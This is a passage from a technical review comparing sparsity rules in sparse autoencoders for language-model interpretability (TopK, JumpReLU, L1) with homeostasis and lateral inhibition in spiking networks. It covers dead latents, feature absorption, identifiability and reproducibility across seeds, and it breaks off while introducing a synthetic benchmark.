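SAEs mostly limit how many latents are active for one input, which gives population sparseness. The number of active units affects whether a layer learns parts or templates. Many spiking networks also rely on homeostasis, which slowly adjusts each neuron towards a target level of activity. This limits how often each neuron is active across many inputs, which gives lifetime sparseness. Both approaches can learn edges from photographs, but they conflict more on language, where some features are thousands of times as common as others.

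### What each rule holds fixed

| Rule | What it holds fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | The cost of each unit of activity | Active latents per input; how often each latent is active |
| TopK | The number of active latents per input | How often each latent is active |
| BatchTopK | The average number of active latents per input, during training | The number for any one input; how often each latent is active |
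| JumpReLU | The cost of each active latent in training, then a learned threshold for each | Active latents per input; how often each latent is active |
| Inhibition weighted by overlap, as in LCA | The cost of each unit of activity and the inhibition between each pair | Active latents per input; how often each latent is active |
| Homeostasis, as in SAILnet | The average number of spikes from each neuron | Active neurons and spikes for any one input |

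The L1 penalty is the same for two latents at strength 1 as for one at strength 2, so it limits total activity and only indirectly the number of active latents. It also shrinks the strengths of active latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a ReLU's threshold determines whether a latent is active and is also the zero point from which its strength is measured. With a threshold of 0.2, a value of 1 therefore becomes 0.8. JumpReLU separates the two functions, so the latent keeps its full value of 1.

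JumpReLU thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active latents, so there is no gradient to train on. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) solves this by substituting an artificial gradient when a latent's value is close to its threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses this method to learn a separate threshold for each latent. SAILnet also gives each neuron its own threshold, but it adjusts that threshold according to the neuron's firing rate, whereas JumpReLU thresholds are trained to reduce the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

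TopK avoids both the penalty and its tuning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that TopK reconstructed language model activity better than a ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with the size of the SAE. But TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number vary between inputs, and their SAE used a single latent for some and more than 80 for others. Many of the inputs that needed very few latents were the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

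Noise affects these rules differently, which matters for any comparison with spikes. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the encoder's values before selecting the latents. JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 active latents had 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, and 30 per cent more than the target at another. TopK and BatchTopK kept the intended number by construction, although noise could still change which latents they selected.

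### Competition that ignores overlap

In the earlier recipe example, TopK with k = 2 kept a law latent of 0.8 alongside the correct recipe latent of 1, so it reconstructed the input as (0.6, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Inhibition weighted by overlap would silence the law latent.

*Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2019) uses a k-winner rule as a rough description of fast inhibition shared by a whole layer. Its network, which has no spikes, sorts the units' inputs, picks a value between the kth highest and the next, and subtracts it from every unit. With the paper's example setting, that value would be 0.75 here, leaving 0.25 for recipe, 0.05 for law and −0.15 for French. Law stays above zero because every unit loses the same amount, however much its atom overlaps with the winner's.

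Makhzani and Frey derive TopK selection from an algorithm that selects the k latents that best match the input, refits their strengths together, and repeats the process on what remains of the input. In the example, refitting law and recipe together gives the correct strengths of 0 and 1. The k-sparse autoencoder selects only once and relies on training to make its encoder approximate the refitting.

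They also prove that selecting once finds the right latents if

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms, and z₁ and z_k are the strongest and weakest of the k true latents. The condition is very demanding for a language model. However one arranges 16,384 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma layer, the largest overlap can't be below about 0.019. Even at that limit, and with equally strong latents, the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents. For atoms in random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12 and the guarantee would cover only four.

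TopK can still succeed when the guarantee doesn't apply, as it does here with k = 1. But Makhzani and Frey argue that once the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well, its atoms must overlap little enough for TopK to select the right latents. This doesn't follow, because the wrong latents can also give a perfect reconstruction, as they did in LCA's answer for the French legal text when λ shrank to zero.

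### Equal rates and unequal features

SAILnet gives every neuron the same target, about 0.05 spikes per image patch. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* writes its objective in a form that is easy to compare with the L1 penalty. In the notation used earlier for SAILnet, it is

½ Σᵢₖ (xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)² + Σᵢ θᵢ(nᵢ − p) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(nᵢnⱼ − p²)

The middle term replaces the L1 penalty λ‖a‖₁, which applies the same λ to every latent and lets their average rates differ. SAILnet instead fixes the average rate and adjusts each neuron's θ until the neuron fires that often. The last term constrains pairs of neurons in the same way, and SAILnet adjusts the inhibitory weights until the neurons are uncorrelated.

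The neurons in a trained SAILnet still fire at a fairly wide range of rates. Zylberberg and colleagues attribute this to the size of the learning steps, which keep pushing each threshold above and below its ideal value. Smaller steps narrow the range, so the spread is mostly noise around a shared target, not an adaptation to how common each feature is.

Equal firing rates have a good theoretical argument behind them. Identifying which of 16,384 neurons fired conveys the maximum of 14 bits of information only if all the neurons are equally likely to fire. *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Perrinet, 2019) uses this kind of reasoning to justify making neurons equally likely to be selected. However, the argument is about how efficient the code is, and an efficient code need not give each neuron a single meaning.

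The two aims diverge in language. Ayonrinde (2024) measured how often latents were active in the open SAEs from Gao and colleagues, in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf curve, as word frequencies in English do. For GPT-2, the frequency of the i-th most common latent was roughly proportional to 1/(i + 6.8). On that curve, the most common latent is active about 2,600 times as often as the 20,000th.

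Suppose a homeostatic layer had 16,384 units, with a hundred active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each unit would be active on about 0.6 per cent of tokens. It would take at least 16 units to cover a concept present in 10 per cent of tokens. A unit for a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would be active about 60 times as often as the concept, so at least 98 per cent of the tokens that activated it would not contain the concept.

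Ayonrinde tested a similar constraint in an SAE without spikes or inhibition. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent has a quota of tokens per batch and is active on the tokens that match it best. Quotas that followed a Zipf curve preserved the language model's performance more than 10 per cent better than equal quotas. This is direct evidence that equal rates work poorly for language. However, the constraint was stricter than homeostasis because the quotas applied to every batch rather than to a long-run average. The Zipf curve also describes the latents of trained SAEs, whose frequencies may differ from those of the model's true features. Ayonrinde suggests latents that happen to be active early in training may improve faster and so become even more common.

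Equal quotas have worked well on images. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* used them in 2014, keeping the same percentage of each unit's activations across a batch. On MNIST, a linear classifier trained on the features had an error rate of 1.20 per cent, compared with 1.35 per cent for a k-sparse autoencoder. Pen strokes probably differ much less in frequency than concepts in text.

The conflict also arises only from homeostasis, since inhibition doesn't require neurons to fire at equal rates. LCA has no target rate, and the Poisson VAE learns a separate baseline for each neuron. BeFOND, which extends that line of work to language models, therefore won't necessarily have SAILnet's difficulty with rare features.

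### Keeping units in use

Without homeostasis, a few units can dominate learning. Perrinet found that atoms that learned faster early on were selected more often and so learned even more. In the extreme case, one neuron would learn everything and the others would never be selected. The main algorithm in these experiments already handled overlap by subtracting each selected atom from the input before choosing the next, so explaining away alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will use all its units.

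SAEs have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Resets dead latents during training | 64.7% dead in an SAE with 34 million latents |
| Matched starting weights and an auxiliary loss | The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder's atoms, and dead latents train on the error that the live ones leave | 7% dead with 16 million latents |
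| Auxiliary loss for dying latents | Extends the same training to latents that are active much less often than the Zipf curve predicts | Fewer dead latents |
| Quotas | Make every latent active in every batch | None dead |
| Homeostatic thresholds | Lower the threshold of a neuron that fires too rarely | Few SAILnet neurons with rates near zero |

The auxiliary loss is now common. It typically selects the 512 dead latents with the largest values and trains them to reconstruct the remaining error, with a weight of 1/32 in the total loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a version that selects 256 dead latents, and found at most three of 16,384 latents dead in any SAE. An SAE of moderate size therefore hardly needs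 homeostasis to keep its latents in use.

The two remedies also differ in what an idle unit learns. The auxiliary loss trains it on whatever the other latents have failed to reconstruct. A homeostatic threshold falls until the neuron fires, and the network depends on inhibition to keep it from responding to the same thing as other neurons. Firing quotas eliminate dead latents by definition, so having no dead latents doesn't show that all the latents are useful.

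A latent that looks dead may still be useful. If it detects a concept that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, it has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in any given 10 million tokens. A remedy for dead latents that makes it fire more often could destroy the kind of rare feature that a large SAE is supposed to find.

### Sparsity in time

A spiking network can be sparse in time without being sparse over units. If each of a hundred neurons fires once in 100 milliseconds, each fires rarely but none is silent. If one neuron fires 20 times while the rest stay silent, the activity is sparse over units but not in time. An SAE can be sparse only over units, because each latent has a single value for each token.

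A sparsity penalty can count spikes or active neurons. If it counts every spike, the total is the sum of the spike counts, which corresponds to the L1 penalty. Perrinet instead argues that the change from silence to activity matters most over short periods, and applies a fixed penalty for each active neuron. That corresponds to counting active latents, as JumpReLU training does. The two penalties are equal when no neuron fires more than once.

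First-spike codes meet that condition. Each neuron fires at most once, and the time of its spike indicates how strongly the neuron is driven. In the integrate-and-fire example from earlier, a current of 1.5 produced a first spike after about 11 milliseconds and a current of 1.1 after about 24, so one spike is enough to tell them apart, while a spike count would need a much longer window. In SAILnet, Zylberberg and colleagues found that neurons that spiked more also fired their first spike sooner, so the two codes would give similar results there.

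Reading only first spikes can be misleading, though, because inhibition may not yet have silenced some neurons. In Tang and colleagues' three-neuron example, the second neuron fired a few times before the others silenced it. Its average firing rate over a long window would be close to zero, but it would count as active in a first-spike code.

Spike counts also carry less detail than graded latents. SAILnet represents a patch of 256 pixel values with about 75 spikes. Identifying one of its 1,536 neurons takes at most 10.6 bits, so the neurons' identities convey at most about 800 bits, or about three per pixel. An SAE with 75 active latents would also give each one a precise value. Comparing the numbers of spikes and active latents therefore makes the spiking code look less compact than it is.

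Spiking neurons can also carry information from one moment to the next. Zylberberg and colleagues note that if SAILnet were shown a film, its voltages would still reflect earlier frames, which could keep its description of the scene stable. Standard SAEs have no such memory. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK and BatchTopK correspond to assuming that the latents for different inputs are drawn independently, although neighbouring words in a text are related. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds memory to an SAE without using spikes, by starting from ordinary BatchTopK activations and learning a separate timescale for each feature.

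### Features that are almost always active

All these rules are based on the assumption that useful features are sparse. Yet trained SAEs contain many dense latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and sometimes on half of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these were artifacts of training. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activity of Gemma-2-2B's last layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

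This is good evidence that dense latents represent something in the model's activity, but not that each one is a separate feature. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. An SAE latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. The last layer has more dense latents than the middle layers.

Some dense latents have clear functions. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. Others affect the model's confidence in its next-word prediction.

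One group of latents is harder to reconcile with the idea that a latent has a single meaning. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents that seemed to track the current topic, whatever it was. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model's activity along these directions and asked a second language model which of the two topics the continuation matched. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

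Some real features are dense, but it is uncertain how many. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Equal firing rates would work especially badly for the real dense features. A SAILnet neuron with a target of one spike per twenty inputs could not track a feature present in half of them, so the network would have to divide that feature among several neurons. TopK can represent a dense feature with one latent, but that latent takes one of the k places on every token where it is active.

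### Which concepts a rule can isolate

Sparsity rules also affect which concepts a single latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the set of inputs that activate a latent. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, the boundaries depend on the other latents, and a latent can respond to a limited range of directions. But TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

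They tested the first limit on clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. When a straight line could separate a cluster from the rest, ReLU and JumpReLU both had latents with a perfect F1 score of 1, but their scores never exceeded about 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK's latents had more flexible boundaries but still failed to isolate that cluster.

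The second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster. BatchTopK would probably adjust too, but after training it uses a fixed threshold, which gives it the same flat boundaries as JumpReLU.

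Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both limits. It measures the distances from the input to learned prototypes and makes the latents compete for a total activity of 1, without fixing how many are active. SpaDE had latents with perfect scores for both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the most monosemantic latents on activity from the vision model DINOv2, with ten classes of photograph as the concepts.

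This result supports competition between latents, but the test conditions favoured it. A prototype is much like a winner-take-all template, which works best when each input belongs to one category. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and that SpaDE's latents can become too specialized. A French legal text belongs to two categories, and their experiments don't show whether SpaDE would give it one latent for French and another for law.

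Inhibition weighted by overlap might avoid both limits without using prototypes. In the three-atom example, as λ shrinks to zero, the law latent is active only for inputs whose direction is closer to the law atom than the recipe atom's direction is, at least among inputs with no negative values. The latent is therefore active over a limited range of directions, as with TopK, but the number of active latents can vary. This kind of inhibition would still have difficulty separating concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength, which SpaDE can separate by distance.

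## Whether sparse, uncorrelated units are independent features

The proof that Zylberberg and colleagues give for SAILnet, whose full name includes the word "independent", requires only that no two neurons have correlated firing rates. Full statistical independence would also rule out every other kind of dependence. Interpretability researchers usually want a different property, which is that each unit follows one factor behind the data, such as a text's language or subject. Two such units may well be correlated, because the factors often are.

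### What inhibition leaves behind

Suppose units A and B each fire on half of all inputs, independently of each other, and unit C fires when exactly one of them does. There are four equally likely cases: no unit fires, A and C fire, B and C fire, or A and B fire. Each unit fires half the time and each pair fires together a quarter of the time, as they would if all three units were independent. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, but any two units determine the third.

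Sparse units can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose three neurons each fire on 5 per cent of image patches, and whenever two of them fire, the third does too. If all three fire together on one patch in 400, each pair also fires together on one patch in 400, which is exactly the rate at which SAILnet's inhibitory rule makes no change to their connections. If the neurons were independent, all three would fire together on only one patch in 8,000.

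Anti-Hebbian inhibition removes positive correlations between pairs of neurons. It can leave negative ones, because once the inhibition between two neurons has fallen to zero, the rule can't make them fire together more often. It also can't detect dependence that appears only in larger groups, since SAILnet's objective, as written in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, constrains only pairs. The network's 1,536 neurons form about 1.2 million pairs but about 600 million groups of three, so the rule can't detect most of the possible dependence.

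### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) aims for statistical independence directly. It assumes that the data are mixtures of independent sources and looks for the transformation that separates them. Decorrelation is usually only the first step. Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, with equal variance, and mix them:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The mixtures u and v are uncorrelated, and so is every other rotation of the two sources. Decorrelation is therefore not enough to identify the sources. But if the sources are sparse, usually only one is active, and then u and v have the same absolute value, which makes them strongly dependent though uncorrelated.

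ICA can find the right rotation because mixtures of independent sources tend to have distributions closer to a bell curve than the sources do. It therefore searches for outputs whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible. For many natural signals, these outputs are usually near zero and occasionally large, so ICA and sparse coding often find similar features.

In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) built a spiking version of independent component analysis from local rules. Their neurons learn input weights by STDP while the sum of the weights stays fixed. Each neuron also slowly adjusts its response curve so that its firing rate follows an exponential distribution, low most of the time and occasionally high. With these rules, a single neuron learned one source from a mixture of two, one bar from images of several overlapping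 bars, and an oriented edge from photographs.

The neuron had to adjust its response curve while it learned. When Savin and colleagues fixed the curve at the shape it had reached by the end of a successful run and restarted learning, the neuron failed to learn a bar. A simpler rule that controlled only the average firing rate worked occasionally, after extra tuning. SAILnet learns edges while controlling only the average rate, so this result may be specific to their neuron model.

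A group of such neurons could all learn the same component, so Savin and colleagues connected ten neurons with inhibition that also learned by STDP. The inhibition had to adapt faster than the input weights. The network recovered all ten bars in its test images. The mutual information between the neurons, which captures any kind of dependence, fell during learning along with the correlations.

This is better evidence of independence than most spiking models offer, but a neuron can find an independent component without inhibition, just as it can find an edge. In *General conditions for spiking neurons and plasticity rules*, Brito and Gerstner (2011) found that several combinations of neuron model, STDP rule and homeostasis can perform ICA in a purely feedforward network. The bars test also had fewer bars than pixels, so it didn't test superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Standard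 ICA can't separate more sources than there are dimensions, so superposition requires sparse coding.

### When a sparse code is unique

Sparse coding can recover the true features without assuming that they are independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data that come from a fixed dictionary with at most k active atoms per input. They prove that the dictionary and the latents are unique, apart from the order and scale of the atoms, under two conditions:

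- No two different sets of latents with at most k active can produce the same input.
- The data include enough varied examples of every combination of k atoms.

The French, law and recipe atoms meet the first condition only for k = 1, because two different pairs of latents can each reconstruct the French legal text exactly.

The second condition is extremely hard to meet. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each combination of k active atoms are enough. For 16,384 atoms, that means about 400 million examples with two active at a time and more than 10²⁶⁰ with a hundred. They expect smaller samples to work too, but the theorem can't guarantee that any real SAE has seen enough data.

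Still, the theorem gives the best theoretical reason to expect inhibition and SAEs to find the same features. It applies to any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k latents and the right number of atoms. If a spiking network and an SAE both did this on suitable data, their features would have to match. This would hold even if the features were correlated, as long as every combination sometimes occurred.

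Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random projection to halve the number of dimensions in 16 × 16-pixel patches of photographs, then trained sparse coding on the result. The atoms looked like noise, but the latents corresponded to the usual oriented edges in the original patches, even though sparse coding had access only to the projected data.

### Why sparse autoencoders miss the conditions

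SAEs don't reconstruct language model activity exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) suggested that poor inference and training might explain why SAEs find different features from run to run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested this and two other possible causes.

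SAEs learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms because their latents can't be negative, but recovery theorems don't allow two atoms to lie along the same line. Atoms that are active together may also be too similar for the theorems to apply. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Finally, the one-pass encoder may be too simple to find the best latents.

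They addressed these problems one at a time. They first allowed negative latents and kept the k largest in absolute value, then added a penalty on overlap between atoms likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that updates the latents five times, using a learned matrix that lets each latent influence the others. This matrix corresponds to lateral inhibition in LCA, though training can give it any weights.

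The table compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. "Atom similarity" is the average cosine between matched atoms. "Shared latents" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data have 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions.

| Model | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: shared latents | Pythia-160M: atom similarity | Pythia-160M: shared latents |
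|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, the iterative encoder made the results almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison is a little unfair to TopK, because the true latents were often negative and a TopK SAE would have needed twice as many atoms to represent them. But the iterative encoder also did far better than the one-pass encoders that allowed negative latents.

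On both Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, the iterative encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and also the lowest agreement between seeds. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activity isn't a sum of a few fixed atoms, in which case a more flexible encoder may have more good solutions. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and we can't infer from either how well inhibition fixed by the atoms' overlaps would do.

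Allowing negative latents improved agreement in both real models, but it may not make the latents easier to interpret. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built SAEs whose latents can take either sign, hoping to represent pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" with one latent. In a blinded check, they rarely found an opposition they could name between a latent's positive and negative sides. Spiking neurons can't fire a negative number of spikes, and Zylberberg and colleagues treat two SAILnet neurons with opposite receptive fields as the equivalent of one signed unit.

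### How far different seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

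Latents can be much more reproducible in smaller SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its overlap with one of that SAE's atoms was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. By this rather generous standard, the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. The next table gives the share of stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and of unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

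| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This counts somewhat against the idea that competition leads to the true features, because latents compete in a TopK SAE but not in a ReLU SAE. Among TopK SAEs, however, stronger competition (a lower k) gave fewer unstable latents, with 5.3 per cent at k = 32 and 11.8 per cent at k = 80. LCA also uses an L1 penalty and might be similarly stable, but these experiments didn't include it.

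More training data makes features more stable only up to a point. In the main TopK set-up, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features passed a strict one-to-one matching test. With 50 million, 29 per cent passed. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has settled on a particular set of features.

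Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents occupy a similar, relatively low-dimensional part of the activity space in every SAE, although the individual atoms differ, so they aren't just noise. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane did so in only about a quarter. The SAEs recovered the plane but learned different directions within it.

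Hillar and Sommer's first condition fails in such a plane because any three atoms there are linearly dependent. Inhibition would probably not remove the ambiguity. It can select the best latents for a given set of atoms, but it can't distinguish the true set from others that describe the data equally well. However, Vafaii and colleagues found that removing the lateral interactions made BeFOND worse at recovering known atoms as their overlap increased, so inhibition may still help when one set of atoms fits the data best.

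Unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. They tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them affected reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Even so, there may be no answer to which of two word-fragment latents a model really has.

### Separate units for correlated factors

If the factors behind the data are correlated, a layer can't both represent each factor faithfully with one unit and keep its units uncorrelated. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show that factors don't need to be independent to get separate units in layers that reconstruct the factors perfectly, use as little energy as possible and have no negative activity.

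If two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, a neuron that represents one of them needs a constant of 1 added to its activity to keep it from going negative. In this simple case, separate neurons use less energy if the sum of their squared constants, here 2, is less than the squared constant of a single neuron that represents both factors. If both factors can be −1 at once, the combined neuron needs a constant of 2, with a square of 4, so separate neurons use less energy. If the factors' sum never falls below −1.2, the combined neuron needs a constant of only 1.2, with a square of 1.44, so it uses less energy than separate neurons.

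Mixing of factors within a neuron therefore depends mainly on whether the factors can take extreme values in every combination. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if every such combination can occur, the best code gives each neuron a single factor, even when the factors are correlated. In one data set, removing a single point was enough to make neurons mix factors. They also found that in trained nonlinear networks, removing extreme combinations caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left the range intact.

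These networks have no spikes or lateral inhibition, and they have enough neurons for every factor, so superposition doesn't arise. But the result suggests that forcing units to be uncorrelated is the wrong way to get one factor per unit, because units that each represent one of several correlated factors will be correlated too.

### Nested concepts and feature absorption

When one concept is nested in another, the narrower one never occurs without the broader one. For example, every text about India is also about Asia. This violates Hillar and Sommer's condition that every combination must occur, and a similar assumption in Nelson and colleagues' theorem. It also makes mixing the two concepts efficient in Dorrell and colleagues' model, because a neuron for "Asia but not India" never needs to go negative.

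SAEs often learn this kind of unit. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes feature absorption with the same example: the SAE learns one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Researchers usually measure absorption using the first letters of words. A latent for words that start with S may activate on most of them but miss a few, because more specific latents activate on those words instead. Researchers identify these cases by looking for words where the main latent fails, a simple classifier trained on the activity succeeds, and another latent supplies the missing information about the first letter.

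This happens because absorption lowers the sparse coding objective. Suppose Asia has the direction (1, 0) and India (0, 1), so that a text about India gives (1, 1), and let λ be 0.2 as before. With these two atoms, both latents settle at 0.8 and the objective is 0.36. If the mixture (0.71, 0.71) replaces the India atom, one latent at 1.21 is enough and the objective falls to 0.26. For other texts about Asia, the objective is the same with either dictionary. Absorption therefore lowers the total, although it leaves no atom for India alone.

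When the dictionary contains the mixed atom, LCA's inhibition lowers the Asia latent's voltage on a text about India from 1 to 0.14, which is below the threshold, so the latent doesn't activate. An SAE has to learn suitable encoder weights to get the same effect. In theory, then, better inference won't eliminate absorption and may make it more complete. The closest experimental evidence comes from the absorption scores of matching pursuit SAEs, which subtract each chosen atom from the input before choosing the next.

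Anti-Hebbian inhibition looks even worse. Suppose 20 per cent of texts are about Asia and 2 per cent are about India. If the India unit fires on every text about India, the Asia unit must stay silent on about 82 per cent of those texts to be uncorrelated with it. A learning rule that removes the correlation would therefore create the gaps that interpretability researchers call absorption. This follows from the arithmetic, but it has not been tested in the spiking networks described so far, which learned from images without labelled hierarchies.

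The opposite can also happen. *HiPACE* (2026), which also uses the name absorption, analyses cases where a shared latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. If k specific concepts are active, the shared latent saves k − 1 active latents but loses the details that distinguish them. Write α for the size of those details. The shared latent becomes cheaper when the cost of an active latent exceeds

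λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With two active concepts and α at 0.5, this happens when the sparsity penalty exceeds 0.5. A strong penalty can therefore erase specific concepts, while a weaker one may keep them but leave gaps in the general concept.

A general latent may also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Inhibition would do little to prevent this, since the three are rarely active on the same token. Requiring equal firing rates would probably make such splits more likely, because a common concept would have to be divided among several units.

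More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on at most a tenth of the data often had less absorption than the reference trained on all of it. This fits the idea that absorption comes from the training objective.

### Independence between neighbouring inputs

Standard SAEs also treat their inputs as independent, ignoring the relation between neighbouring words. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, published in October 2026, makes the same point about neighbouring patches of an image. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the SAE's training loss, so training doesn't teach the SAE that patches of grass tend to be next to each other. A single region can then activate different latents in different patches, and a latent for grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn.

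The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the latents into two groups. The first group describes what a patch shares with its neighbours, and the encoder estimates these latents from the neighbours alone. The second describes whatever remains. The training objective favours similar values across neighbouring patches in the first group and different values in the second.

Spatial-SAE recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2 with TopK, it raised the score for matching labelled concepts from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 matches the performance of a classifier trained on the labels. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. Removing the assumption about neighbours while keeping both groups of latents lowered the synthetic scores, so part of the improvement comes from that assumption.

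Lateral inhibition as LCA uses it wouldn't address this problem, because it acts between latents for the same patch. Inhibition between neighbouring patches could make the problem worse if a grass unit in one patch suppressed the grass unit in the next. Spatial-SAE includes something similar for local details, where contrast between neighbours is useful, but for large regions it needs units that reinforce one another across patches. The sheets of spiking neurons that Bill and colleagues analysed combine local competition with wider excitation, so they might be a better starting point than inhibition alone, though the study did not test this use.

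## Whether inhibition recovers known features better than a trained encoder

One argument for a trained one-pass encoder is that it takes less computation than an iterative method. In the Gemma layer from the earlier example, with 16,384 latents, one pass takes about 38 million multiplications per token. An iterative method does at least that much work at every step, and according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA usually needs 100 to 300 steps. The extra computation may also achieve very little. If the atoms are wrong, better inference only describes the input more accurately in terms of the wrong features, and even if they are right, a well-trained encoder may already be close enough.

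Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers generate artificial activity from features they have chosen and check how well each method recovers them.

### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The most common features occur in up to 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest in 0.05 per cent. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies of nested concepts. The activity is the sum of the active atoms, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

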